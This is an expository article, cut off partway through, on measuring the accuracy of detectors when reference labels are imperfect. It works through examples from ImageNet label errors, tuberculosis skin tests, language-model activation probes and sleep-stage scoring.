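# Validating detectors of internal states when the reference labels are noisy

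## Detectors, reference labels and the measures of accuracy

A *detector* is a procedure that turns a measurement into a score or a yes/no call about a state that nobody can observe directly. Examples include a program that assigns sleep stages from brain waves, a polygraph, and a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal numbers whether its answer is wrong. Researchers judge a detector by comparing its calls with *reference labels*, which come from people, clinical scales, other tests or other models. The *true state* is the condition the person or model is actually in, which the labels ought to record. Labels are sometimes wrong, so a detector's reported accuracy depends on the labels' errors as well as its own.

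The difficulty is easy to see with photographs, because people can look at them again. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with its subject, that researchers use to test image classifiers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a classifier to pick out, from 50,000 of these photographs, the 5,440 whose labels clashed most with its predictions. Five paid workers looked at each one, and the label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of them saw the labelled thing in the picture. The label was wrong in 2,916 cases and right in 2,524. A wrong label did not always mean that the classifier was right, since the workers settled on its preferred alternative in only 1,428 cases, about a quarter of the 5,440. In the other cases with wrong labels, they saw both things, saw neither, or could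 not agree.

So a disagreement between detector and label does not show which is wrong, and how often the label is wrong varies by dataset. In the same study, the label was wrong in 15% of the suspect cases from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in 90% of those from AudioSet, a set of sound clips. The study did not recheck cases where the classifier and label agreed, so it missed any in which both gave the same wrong answer.

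Medical researchers call a version of this shortcut discrepancy analysis. Everyone takes two imperfect tests, and only the people with conflicting results take a further test. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that methodologists generally advise against it because its estimates are biased. Since only disagreements are re-tested, a re-test can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the detector's measured accuracy can only go up. Re-testing is also harder for consciousness or deception than for a photograph, because there is often no better test.

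### The measures

Suppose that 1,000 people take a test for some state, and that for once the true state of each is known.

| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Detector negative | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of people who are in the state, here 30%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people in the state whom the detector calls positive, here 240 of 300, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people not in the state whom it calls negative, here 560 of 700, also 80%. *Accuracy* is the share of all calls that are correct, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Accuracy alone can make a useless detector look good, because one that called everybody negative would be correct for 70% of these people while finding nobody in the state.

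*Cohen's kappa* deals with this by discounting agreement that would arise by chance. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two raters who toss fair coins still agree half of the time. The formula, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets out, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's version works out Pe from how often each party gives each answer. In the table the detector is positive 38% of the time and the true state 30%, so Pe = 0.38 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.548, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa treats the two parties alike: swap detector and label and the value stays the same, so it cannot tell anyone which of them to trust.

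Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and their sensitivity and specificity then depend on where the user sets the cut-off. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

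These figures are *true* accuracies if the columns of the table record the true state. Medical researchers call a reference with perfect sensitivity and specificity a gold standard. Without one, the columns record fallible labels, and the same calculations give *apparent* accuracies.

### Independent errors, shared errors and criterion mismatch

The gap between apparent and true accuracy depends as much on which cases are mislabelled as on how many. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) illustrates this by simulating a detector like the one above, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and scoring it against labels of varying quality.

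Errors are *independent* when, among cases with the same true state, the label's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A typist who occasionally enters "yes" for "no" makes errors of this kind. If the labels are wrong for a random tenth of the people in each column of the table, the detector and the label agree that 230 people are positive. Of these, 216 really are in the state, and both the detector and the label are wrong about the other 14. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains that any count of apparent true positives mixes these two groups. The labels mark 340 people as positive, so apparent sensitivity is 230/340, or 68%. Apparent accuracy is 74%, although the detector itself has not changed.

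The loss also depends on prevalence. If only 10% of people were in the state, the same detector and the same rate of labelling errors would give an apparent sensitivity of 50%, because half the people labelled as being in the state would not be in it. Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity to other measures because they do not vary with prevalence, but Foody and Huang show that this advantage can disappear when the reference is imperfect.

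Errors are *shared* when the label and the detector tend to be wrong on the same cases. For example, a radiologist and a program that read the same blurred scan may both miss the same tumour. Suppose the labels are again wrong for a tenth of each group, but only for people the detector also gets wrong. Seventy false alarms now count as hits and thirty misses count as correct negatives, so apparent accuracy rises to 90%.

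| | Against the true state | Against labels with independent errors | Against labels with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 68% | 91% |
| Specificity | 80% | 77% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Both sets of labels are wrong equally often, and both mark 340 people as positive. An investigator who knew the labels' exact error rate would still not know whether to adjust the detector's score up or down. Foody and Huang give a more extreme example, in which the detector is right 50% of the time, as it would be by chance, and the labels are wrong in 30% of cases, all of which the detector also gets wrong. The detector and the labels agree on the 50% of cases the detector gets right and the 30% they both get wrong, so the detector's apparent accuracy is 80%.

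Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but moderate overlap can also distort measured accuracy substantially. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the infected patients and never gives a false positive. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is its true value. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, its apparent sensitivity is 96%. Independent errors lowered specificity in this example but did not change sensitivity, because everyone with a positive label had typhoid.

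*Criterion mismatch* occurs when labels, however carefully assigned, consistently record something other than the state the detector is meant to detect. Using more labellers, or more diligent ones, does not fix this. For example, labels that mark which of a language model's statements are false do not identify which are lies, because a model can also produce a falsehood when it has the facts wrong. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) addresses this by discarding every question to which the model does not know the right answer, so that a false answer is less likely to result from ignorance.

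Computer scientists who simulate label noise use slightly different terms. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, separates random noise, noise that depends only on the true class, and noise that depends on the features of the individual case. The first two produce independent errors. Errors shared by the reference and the detector require case-dependent noise, because the detector works from the case's features. The review finds that researchers rarely simulate case-dependent noise, although it considers this kind the most compelling, so methods that perform well on simulated noise have usually not been tested on shared errors. Formulas for correcting apparent accuracy exist, but Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, found them useful only with reliable information on how imperfect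 the reference is and how its errors correlate with the detector's.

### Training labels and test labels

Most modern detectors learn from labelled examples, so labels are used both to fit the detector and to score it. Errors in the *training labels* may make the detector worse, while errors in the *test labels* only make its measured accuracy wrong.

Training on many examples can average out much of the noise in the labels. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011) deliberately corrupted the labels of several datasets and compared learning methods. On a task of classifying parts of outdoor scenes, with 28% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 96% to 77%. That method copies the label of the single most similar example, even when the label is wrong. A linear classifier, which draws one boundary from all the examples together,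 fell only from 90% to 86%. Random mistakes largely cancel when a method pools enough examples, but the detector will learn systematic ones.

A larger sample does not, however, correct for errors in the test labels. In the worked example, independent errors lowered a true accuracy of 80% to an apparent 74%. With a million people instead of a thousand, the apparent accuracy would still be 74%, though the estimate would be more precise.

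The two problems can also combine. Northcutt and colleagues scored image classifiers on ImageNet before and after correcting the test labels. The ranking of the models did not change. But on the mislabelled images, the larger models matched the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones did, and the correct labels less often. The larger models had learned the systematic mistakes of the labelling process, and reproducing them raised their scores on the original labels. If the share of mislabelled test images had been only 6% higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

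Two standard statistical checks, cross-validation and the bootstrap, do not catch any of this. *Cross-validation* splits the data into parts, fits the detector on all but one and scores it on the part left out, repeating this until every part has been left out once. It guards against a detector that has only memorised its examples. The *bootstrap* draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the accuracy on each. The spread of the results shows how much the accuracy might have differed with other cases. Both methods measure sampling variation and take the labels as given. Brodley and Friedl warn that when one process has labelled all of the data, high cross-validated accuracy may only mean that the method has closely fitted that process's systematic errors.

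### Probes

Several of the detectors in later sections are *probes* of language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them in the light of the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such recordings to predict some property, such as whether the statement the model has just processed is true. The usual linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and converts the total into a probability:

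p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, compare probing to the way neuroscientists decode brain scans, except that one point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while every activation in a language model can be inspected. They cite a probe by Bürger and colleagues that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The procedure in *LUMOS* (2026) is fairly typical. The researchers pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, record the activations at the last token in every layer, fit a separate probe to each layer, and keep the layer with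 the highest AUROC on data set aside for choosing it. Results vary a lot between tasks and methods. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which scores answers along a single direction in the activations, reports an AUROC of 0.693, meaning that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one in about 69% of pairs.

A probe that is flexible enough can memorise its training examples, whatever the activations contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised for this, in which the same probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy on these *sham labels* is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for more elaborate ones, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Even with this control, a high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model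 uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a low score is also ambiguous, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Probes, like other detectors, need labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests whether probes can find the point where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Its stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect. The researchers disclose these errors, but they used the same labels to train the probes and to compute the reported results. A probe that learned to reproduce the errors would therefore have scored higher.

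## Two tuberculosis skin tests and no certain diagnosis

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, set out to measure the accuracy of a new tuberculosis test, the Tine test, without knowing for certain who had tuberculosis. The established test was the Mantoux test. In both, a clinician introduces tuberculin, an extract of the tuberculosis bacterium, into the skin of the arm. A hardened swelling above a fixed size after 48 hours counts as positive. The data came from two earlier studies in which everyone had both tests. One covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, where tuberculosis was rare, and the other 1,322 people at the Missouri State Sanatorium, where it was common.

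| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

The Tine test can be scored using the Mantoux results as reference labels. In the school district, the Tine test was positive for 14 of the 18 people with a positive Mantoux result and negative for 528 of the other 537, so its apparent sensitivity was 78% and its apparent specificity 98%. In the sanatorium, the figures were 97% and 91%. The Tine test may have worked differently in the two places, but errors in the Mantoux test could also produce these differences. A few false positives make up a large share of the positive labels where tuberculosis is rare, and missed cases make up a large share of the negative labels where it is common.

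Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. They warn that treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as error-free biases the estimated error rates of the others.

### Apparent accuracy

A formula gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the prevalence, SeR and SpR the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and SeD and SpD those of the detector. If the errors are independent, a person in the state receives a positive label and a positive call with probability SeR × SeD. A person not in the state receives both, wrongly, with probability (1 − SpR) × (1 − SpD). Apparent sensitivity is the share of positively labelled people whom the detector also calls positive:

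apparent sensitivity = [p·SeR·SeD + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)(1 − SpD)] / [p·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)].

The same reasoning for negative labels gives

apparent specificity = [(1 − p)·SpR·SpD + p(1 − SeR)(1 − SeD)] / [(1 − p)·SpR + p(1 − SeR)].

Suppose 30% of 2,000 people are in some state, the reference has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

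| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| In the state, detector positive | 459 | 81 |
| In the state, detector negative | 51 | 9 |
| Not in the state, detector positive | 7 | 133 |
| Not in the state, detector negative | 63 | 1,197 |
| Total | 580 | 1,420 |

The detector is positive for 466 of the 580 people with positive labels, an apparent sensitivity of 80%. It is negative for 1,206 of the 1,420 with negative labels, an apparent specificity of 85%. A perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94%, because it would disagree with the 12% of positive labels and 6% of negative labels that are wrong.

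Suppose a detector reproduces the reference's results exactly, including its mistakes. Its true sensitivity and specificity are those of the reference, 85% and 95%, but both appear to be 100% when measured against the reference. Anyone who ranked detectors by apparent accuracy would prefer this copy to the perfect detector.

Real detectors usually share some of the reference's errors and not others. Umemneku Chikere (2020), in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance When Using Imperfect Reference*, expresses the overlap as a covariance. Among people in the state it is

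P(both positive) − SeR·SeD = ρ√[SeR(1 − SeR)·SeD(1 − SeD)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two results in that group. People not in the state have a covariance of their own, with specificities in place of sensitivities. To allow for shared errors, one multiplies the two covariances by p and 1 − p and adds both to the numerator of each formula for apparent accuracy.

| Detector | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
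|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 90% | 80%, 85% |
| Errors correlated at 0.4 | 90%, 90% | 91%, 89% |
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 88%, 94% |
| Exact copy of the reference | 85%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

With a correlation of 0.4 in both groups, the apparent figures almost match the true ones because two effects happen to nearly cancel. The labels' errors lower the detector's score, and the overlap raises it.

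### The effect on AUROC

For detectors that produce scores, the effect of independent errors takes a simpler form. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the labelled positives and b the share among the labelled negatives. AUROC compares a random labelled positive with a random labelled negative. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b) both labels are right, and the labelled positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability ab both are wrong, and the comparison is reversed. In the remaining pairs one label is wrong, so the two people have the same true state and either is equally likely to score higher. Adding these up gives

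observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues prove this rule in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). In the example, a is 70/580, or 0.121, and b is 90/1,420, or 0.063, so the multiplier is 0.816. A true AUROC of 0.95 appears as 0.87, and a perfect AUROC of 1 appears as 0.91.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence when the labels are correct, but it does when some are wrong, because a and b change with prevalence even if the reference's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 5% of people were in the state, more than half of the positive labels in the example would be wrong, and the true AUROC of 0.95 would appear as 0.71. Two studies could therefore report very different AUROCs for the same detector, even with equally good labellers.

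As long as a + b is below 1, independent errors in the labels shrink the differences between detectors' expected AUROCs without changing their order. Menon and colleagues show that the same is true of the average of sensitivity and specificity, and they give evidence that it is true of few other measures. Independent errors can change the order when detectors are compared by accuracy. In the example, a detector with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 87% is slightly more accurate than the one with 90% for both (90.3% against 90.0%), but it appears slightly less accurate on the noisy labels (83.4% against 83.6%). The results for AUROC and the average of sensitivity and specificity don't hold when the detector and the reference share errors, as the copy of the reference illustrates.

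Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out both an average and a worst case. They were building a set of tasks for language models in which a program computes the right answers, and wanted to know how much harm label errors do in other test sets. For data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, if e of N labels are wrong at random, the expected change in AUROC is about

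(e/N) × |2A − 1|,

where A is the true AUROC. This is the rule above with a and b both equal to e/N. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90 on average, one with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.86, and one that guesses stays at 0.50. The best detectors therefore lose the most, and the differences between them become harder to see.

Label errors change AUROC most when they fall on cases such as a true positive with the highest score. Amit and colleagues put the maximum change at 2e/N, whatever the true AUROC. With 10% of labels wrong, AUROC could change by as much as 0.20, so 0.95 could appear as 0.75. Random errors are very unlikely to change it that much. Errors that depend on the same features as the detector's score could come closer to the maximum, and could also raise AUROC.

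### Correcting for known error rates

If the reference's error rates are known, the formulas can be run backwards. The simplest correction is for prevalence. In the example the reference labels 29% of people as positive, although 30% are in the state. The corrected prevalence is

p = (share labelled positive + SpR − 1) / (SeR + SpR − 1),

which gives (0.29 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.24/0.80, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen investigated the properties of this estimate in 1978.

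Gart and Buck published a correction for a detector's accuracy in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues later published another. Umemneku Chikere shows that the two are algebraically the same. Write N for the number of people, D+ and D− for the numbers whom the detector calls positive and negative, R+ for the number with positive labels, and D+R− and D−R+ for the two kinds of disagreement. Then

true sensitivity = (SpR × D+ − D+R−) / (R+ − (1 − SpR) × N),

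true specificity = (SeR × D− − D−R+) / (SeR × N − R+).

The numerator for sensitivity cancels the detector's false alarms. If errors are independent, the reference correctly labels a share SpR of them as negative, so subtracting the detector's positive calls labelled negative from SpR × D+ removes them. This leaves the number of people in the state whom the detector finds, multiplied by SeR + SpR − 1. The denominator is the number of people in the state multiplied by the same factor. In the example, the detector calls 680 people positive, 214 of them with negative labels, so its sensitivity is (0.95 × 680 − 214) / (580 − 100) = 432/480, or 90%. The specificity formula gives 1,008/1,120, also 90%.

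The correction for sensitivity requires only the reference's specificity, and the correction for specificity requires only its sensitivity. But a small error in either value greatly changes the corresponding corrected estimate. The table shows how estimates from the same data change when an investigator misjudges the reference's specificity, whose true value is 95%.

| Assumed specificity of the reference | Corrected prevalence | Corrected sensitivity of the detector |
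|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 80% |
| 98% | 33% | 84% |
| 95% | 30% | 90% |
| 92% | 27% | 98% |
| 90% | 25% | 105% |

If the assumption is off by three percentage points, the corrected sensitivity changes by six to eight points. If it is five points too pessimistic, the corrected sensitivity is an impossible value. An investigator who gets an impossible value can tell that something is wrong, but one who gets 98% may conclude that the detector is excellent.

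Shared errors make the corrected figures wrong even when the error rates used are exactly right. If the errors of the detector and the reference have a correlation of 0.2, the corrected sensitivity is 96% and the corrected specificity is 93%, instead of 90% for both. With a correlation of 0.4, the corrected sensitivity is 103%. The copy of the reference, whose true sensitivity is 85%, has a corrected sensitivity of 115%.

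Other published corrections may not do better. Umemneku Chikere found in simulations that Staquet's method outperformed one by Brenner. As she presents it, Brenner's formula for independent errors would lower the apparent sensitivity in the example from 80% to 72%, which is further from the true value.

A method by Emerson and colleagues gives a range instead of a single value. The upper limit for sensitivity assumes that the detector found everyone the reference missed and that every positive label it agreed with was correct. The lower limit assumes that it found no one the reference missed and agreed with every wrong positive label. In the example, the range is 66% to 93% for sensitivity and 80% to 91% for specificity. Calculating these limits requires the reference's error rates but doesn't require assuming independence, so the width of the range shows how much of a corrected figure's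 precision comes from that assumption.

### Solving for the error rates

Hui and Walter did not know the error rates of the Mantoux test, so they estimated them together with those of the Tine test. Their method is a simple *latent class model*, which treats the true state as unobserved and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the tests agree and disagree. The Dawid-Skene method applies the same idea to human raters.

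Results from one population are not enough to determine the accuracy of both tests. The table's four counts give only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Many combinations of these values fit the same table exactly. For example, the sanatorium's counts fit a prevalence of 69%, a perfect Mantoux test, and a Tine test with 97% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The same counts fit a prevalence of 70%, a perfect Tine test, and a Mantoux test with 96% sensitivity and 92% specificity equally well.

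A second population supplies three more free proportions. If each test is equally accurate in both places, the second population adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six proportions and six unknowns. Under that assumption, the school district's counts are inconsistent with both explanations above. If the Mantoux test were perfect, the Tine test's sensitivity would have to be 97% in the sanatorium and 78% in the school district. If the Tine test were perfect, the Mantoux test's sensitivity would have to be 96% in the sanatorium and 61% in the school district.

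Each population's table is an average of two unobserved tables, one for people with tuberculosis and one for people without it, weighted by prevalence, so all the tables lie on a straight line. Extending the line from the school district's table past the sanatorium's leads to the table for a population in which everyone has tuberculosis. The assumption of independence determines where to stop. When everyone has the same true state, the two tests' results are unrelated, so the share positive on both tests multiplied by the share negative on both equals the product of the two shares with conflicting results.

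This equality holds at a point beyond the sanatorium where 93.6% of people are positive on both tests, 3.0% only on Mantoux, 3.3% only on Tine and 0.1% on neither. Adding the first two figures gives the Mantoux test's sensitivity, 96.6%, and adding the first and third gives the Tine test's, 96.9%. A second point, beyond the school district in the other direction, is the table for people without tuberculosis and gives the specificities. Hui and Walter got the same values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable.

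| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux sensitivity | 96.6% | 0.7 |
| Mantoux specificity | 99.3% | 0.4 |
| Tine sensitivity | 96.9% | 0.6 |
| Tine specificity | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Prevalence in the school district | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| Prevalence in the sanatorium | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The estimated label errors explain why the Tine test seemed to perform differently in the two places. In the school district, about 4 of the 18 positive Mantoux results were false, and the Tine test usually disagreed with them, which lowered its apparent sensitivity. In the sanatorium, about 32 of the 404 negative Mantoux results were missed cases, and the Tine test found most of them, which lowered its apparent specificity.

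The investigator cannot tell from the counts which hidden table belongs to the people with tuberculosis. Swapping the two tables fits the counts just as well, but implies that both tests are nearly always wrong. The investigator has to use prior knowledge to rule this out, for instance by assuming that the established test's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

Hui and Walter compared their result with a simpler method proposed by Greenberg and Jekel in 1969. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect, but estimates the Tine test's specificity only from the school district and its sensitivity only from the sanatorium. This gives a specificity of 98.3% and a sensitivity of 96.6%, almost the same as the full model. The method works because negative labels are nearly all correct where tuberculosis is rare, and positive labels are nearly all correct where it is common. The full model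 can still be used when the prevalences are less extreme, since it only requires them to differ.

### Assumptions and objections

The method depends on three assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent.

The first assumption, that the two populations differ in prevalence, is easy to check. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would repeat the proportions in the first and add no information. If they were close, small chance variations in the counts would produce large changes in the estimates.

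Equal accuracy is harder to defend, and it tends to conflict with the need for different prevalences, because populations with very different rates of a disease often differ in other ways, such as how advanced it is. By the model's estimates, about 948 people with tuberculosis were in the sanatorium and about 15 in the school district. Almost all the information about sensitivity therefore comes from sanatorium patients, and 15 people are too few to show whether sensitivity was lower among people who were less ill. Hui and Walter suggest splitting one large population by sex or age, which might make equal accuracy more plausible but would usually give a smaller difference in prevalence.

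The independence assumption has attracted the most criticism, including in a 1985 article by Vacek on the effect of dependence between tests. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. But their example uses two skin tests that both measure the body's reaction to tuberculin. A patient whose immune system does not react could test negative on both, and a person who has been exposed to a related bacterium could test positive on both.

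Suppose that in both populations a tenth of the people with tuberculosis did not react to tuberculin, and tested positive only as often as people without the disease. The true sensitivity of each test would then be about 87%. But the model would estimate sensitivities of about 97%, because it would put the non-reactors in the same class as people without the disease, whose test results look the same. It would also estimate the prevalence in the sanatorium at 72% when it was really 80%. The two classes would correspond to people who react to tuberculin and people who do not, a criterion mismatch produced by the tests themselves.

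The counts would not reveal the mistake, because this scenario predicts exactly the same eight numbers. In any case, a model with six unknowns and six free proportions normally fits perfectly, leaving no degrees of freedom to test the fit. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, examines whether tests of fit can detect violations of independence that matter, and the problems it reports apply to latent class models more widely.

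There was some outside evidence for the skin tests, because the investigators at the sanatorium had also given both to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacterium in a laboratory. The Mantoux test missed about 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test about 3.3%, compared with the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. If a tenth of the patients had been non-reactors, each test would have missed about 47 instead of 11 or 12. This is good evidence that the tests did not share many misses, at least among patients ill enough to have a positive culture. It is not evidence about shared false positives, because all the patients had tuberculosis.

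Many later studies gave readers less information for judging their results. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies that used these models. In 61% of the applications, the model assumed two classes with independent errors within each, and 28% of the studies reported no information for checking the model's assumptions or performance. Latent class analysis remains in use. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, a study of a parasitic infection among women in Cameroon, applies it to a genital DNA test, urine microscopy and visual examination. The study says the method allows unbiased estimates of accuracy and prevalence, which is true only if the model's assumptions hold.

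### Dependence terms, priors and more tests

Statisticians have responded by adding dependence to the model, for example through the covariances described above. With two tests, this makes the problem unsolvable again. Two covariances raise the number of unknowns to eight, and adding more populations does not help because every population's table still lies on the same straight line between the two hidden tables. Without independence, the data no longer determine where on that line the hidden tables are.

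One remedy is to add outside information through Bayesian analysis. The investigator expresses existing knowledge about a test, such as a specificity that is probably between 95% and 99%, as a probability distribution called a prior, and combines it with the counts. This is better than treating an uncertain error rate as known, because the result reflects that uncertainty. But where many combinations of values fit the data equally well, the prior determines which are judged more probable, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce its influence. In simulations with three dependent tests, Umemneku Chikere found that the choice of prior affected some ways of modelling dependence more than others.

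Adding tests helps more directly. Three tests in one population give seven free proportions, exactly enough to estimate seven unknowns under independence. Four tests give fifteen proportions for nine unknowns, leaving room to estimate some dependence or check the fit. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2016) used five tests in 749 South African children hospitalized with suspected tuberculosis: bacterial culture, microscopy, a DNA test called Xpert, a tuberculin skin test and a chest X-ray. It estimated that 27% of the children had the disease (95% credible interval 21% to 35%). These tests are more varied than two skin tests, but culture, microscopy and Xpert all detect the bacterium in a sample, so all three could miss it if the sample contained too little.

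Extra tests also have limits. Five tests produce 32 possible patterns of results, and some patterns will occur in few patients or none. *Diagnostic test analyses in search of their gold standard*, a review of models that allow for dependence, points out that such sparse data cause problems for all likelihood-based methods, and that researchers often ignore this. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also cite studies in which models with different forms of dependence each fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Choosing between such models requires knowledge of how the tests work, or a better reference for some of the patients.

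### Composite references and discrepant analysis

A *composite reference* avoids the modelling by combining several imperfect tests through a fixed rule. The detector's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the example had two references, each with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and all errors were independent. If one positive result is enough for a positive label, the composite misses few people but produces more false positives. The detector, whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, appears to have 75% sensitivity and 89% specificity. If both results must be positive, it appears to have 89% sensitivity and 81% specificity.

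The strict rule gets sensitivity nearly right, and the lenient rule gets specificity nearly right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a method by Tang and colleagues that therefore takes each figure from the rule that measures it better. In the example, it gives 89% for both. Like the simpler corrections, the method does not account for errors that the detector shares with the references.

A composite is also risky if it includes the test under evaluation. *Of gastro and the gold standard*, a study of norovirus tests, counted a sample as positive if electron microscopy was positive or if an immunoassay and a genetic test were both positive. It then used this composite to evaluate the same three tests. Under that rule, a positive electron microscopy result can never count as a false positive, so electron microscopy's measured specificity must be 100%. The study also suggests that composites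 may give unbiased results when errors are independent, but the example above shows that independence alone is not enough. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, which compared the approaches on tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs, recommends giving latent class models greater consideration.

Discrepant (or discrepancy) analysis re-tests only the people on whom the two tests disagree, which is 328 of the 2,000 in the example. Even a perfect extra test would not correct the results for the 7 people whom both tests wrongly classify as positive or the 9 whom both wrongly classify as negative. The detector would then appear to have a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 90.5%, both slightly higher than the true values.

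The bias is small there because the extra test is perfect and the shared mistakes are few. But a worthless extra test also improves the detector's score. If a coin toss settled each disagreement, about half would become agreements. The detector's apparent sensitivity would rise from 80% to 91%, and its apparent specificity from 85% to 92%. An extra test that worked the same way as the detector would tend to agree with it, and could raise both figures to nearly 100%.

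Researchers have proposed also re-testing a sample of the cases where the detector and the reference agree, which would give some indication of how often both are wrong. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues conclude that more research is needed to establish whether this removes the bias or reduces it enough.

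## Sleep staging with several human scorers

Each person in Hui and Walter's data had only two tests, but any number of experts can label the same sleep recording. Electrodes record the sleeper's brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A technician divides the night into about a thousand 30-second *epochs* and assigns each to one of the five stages in the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). These are wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and three stages of non-REM sleep, from N1, the light sleep of someone dropping off, to N3, deep sleep with large slow waves. Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Dreem Open Datasets* that scoring one night takes half an hour to an hour, which is one reason to automate it.

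The true sleep stage is partly a matter of definition. Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* that an epoch with 20% slow waves counts as N3 and one with 18% as N2. The true stage of such an epoch is the one a scorer would assign by applying the manual without mistakes. Other epochs are ambiguous even to a careful scorer, for example when the sleeper passes from N2 to N3 partway through.

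### How often scorers agree

The largest comparison, *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013), used data from the AASM's training programme, with more than 3.2 million decisions by over 2,500 scorers on the same 1,800 epochs. On average, scorers chose the majority's stage 82.6% of the time. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven centres each scored the same 50 whole-night recordings. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies.

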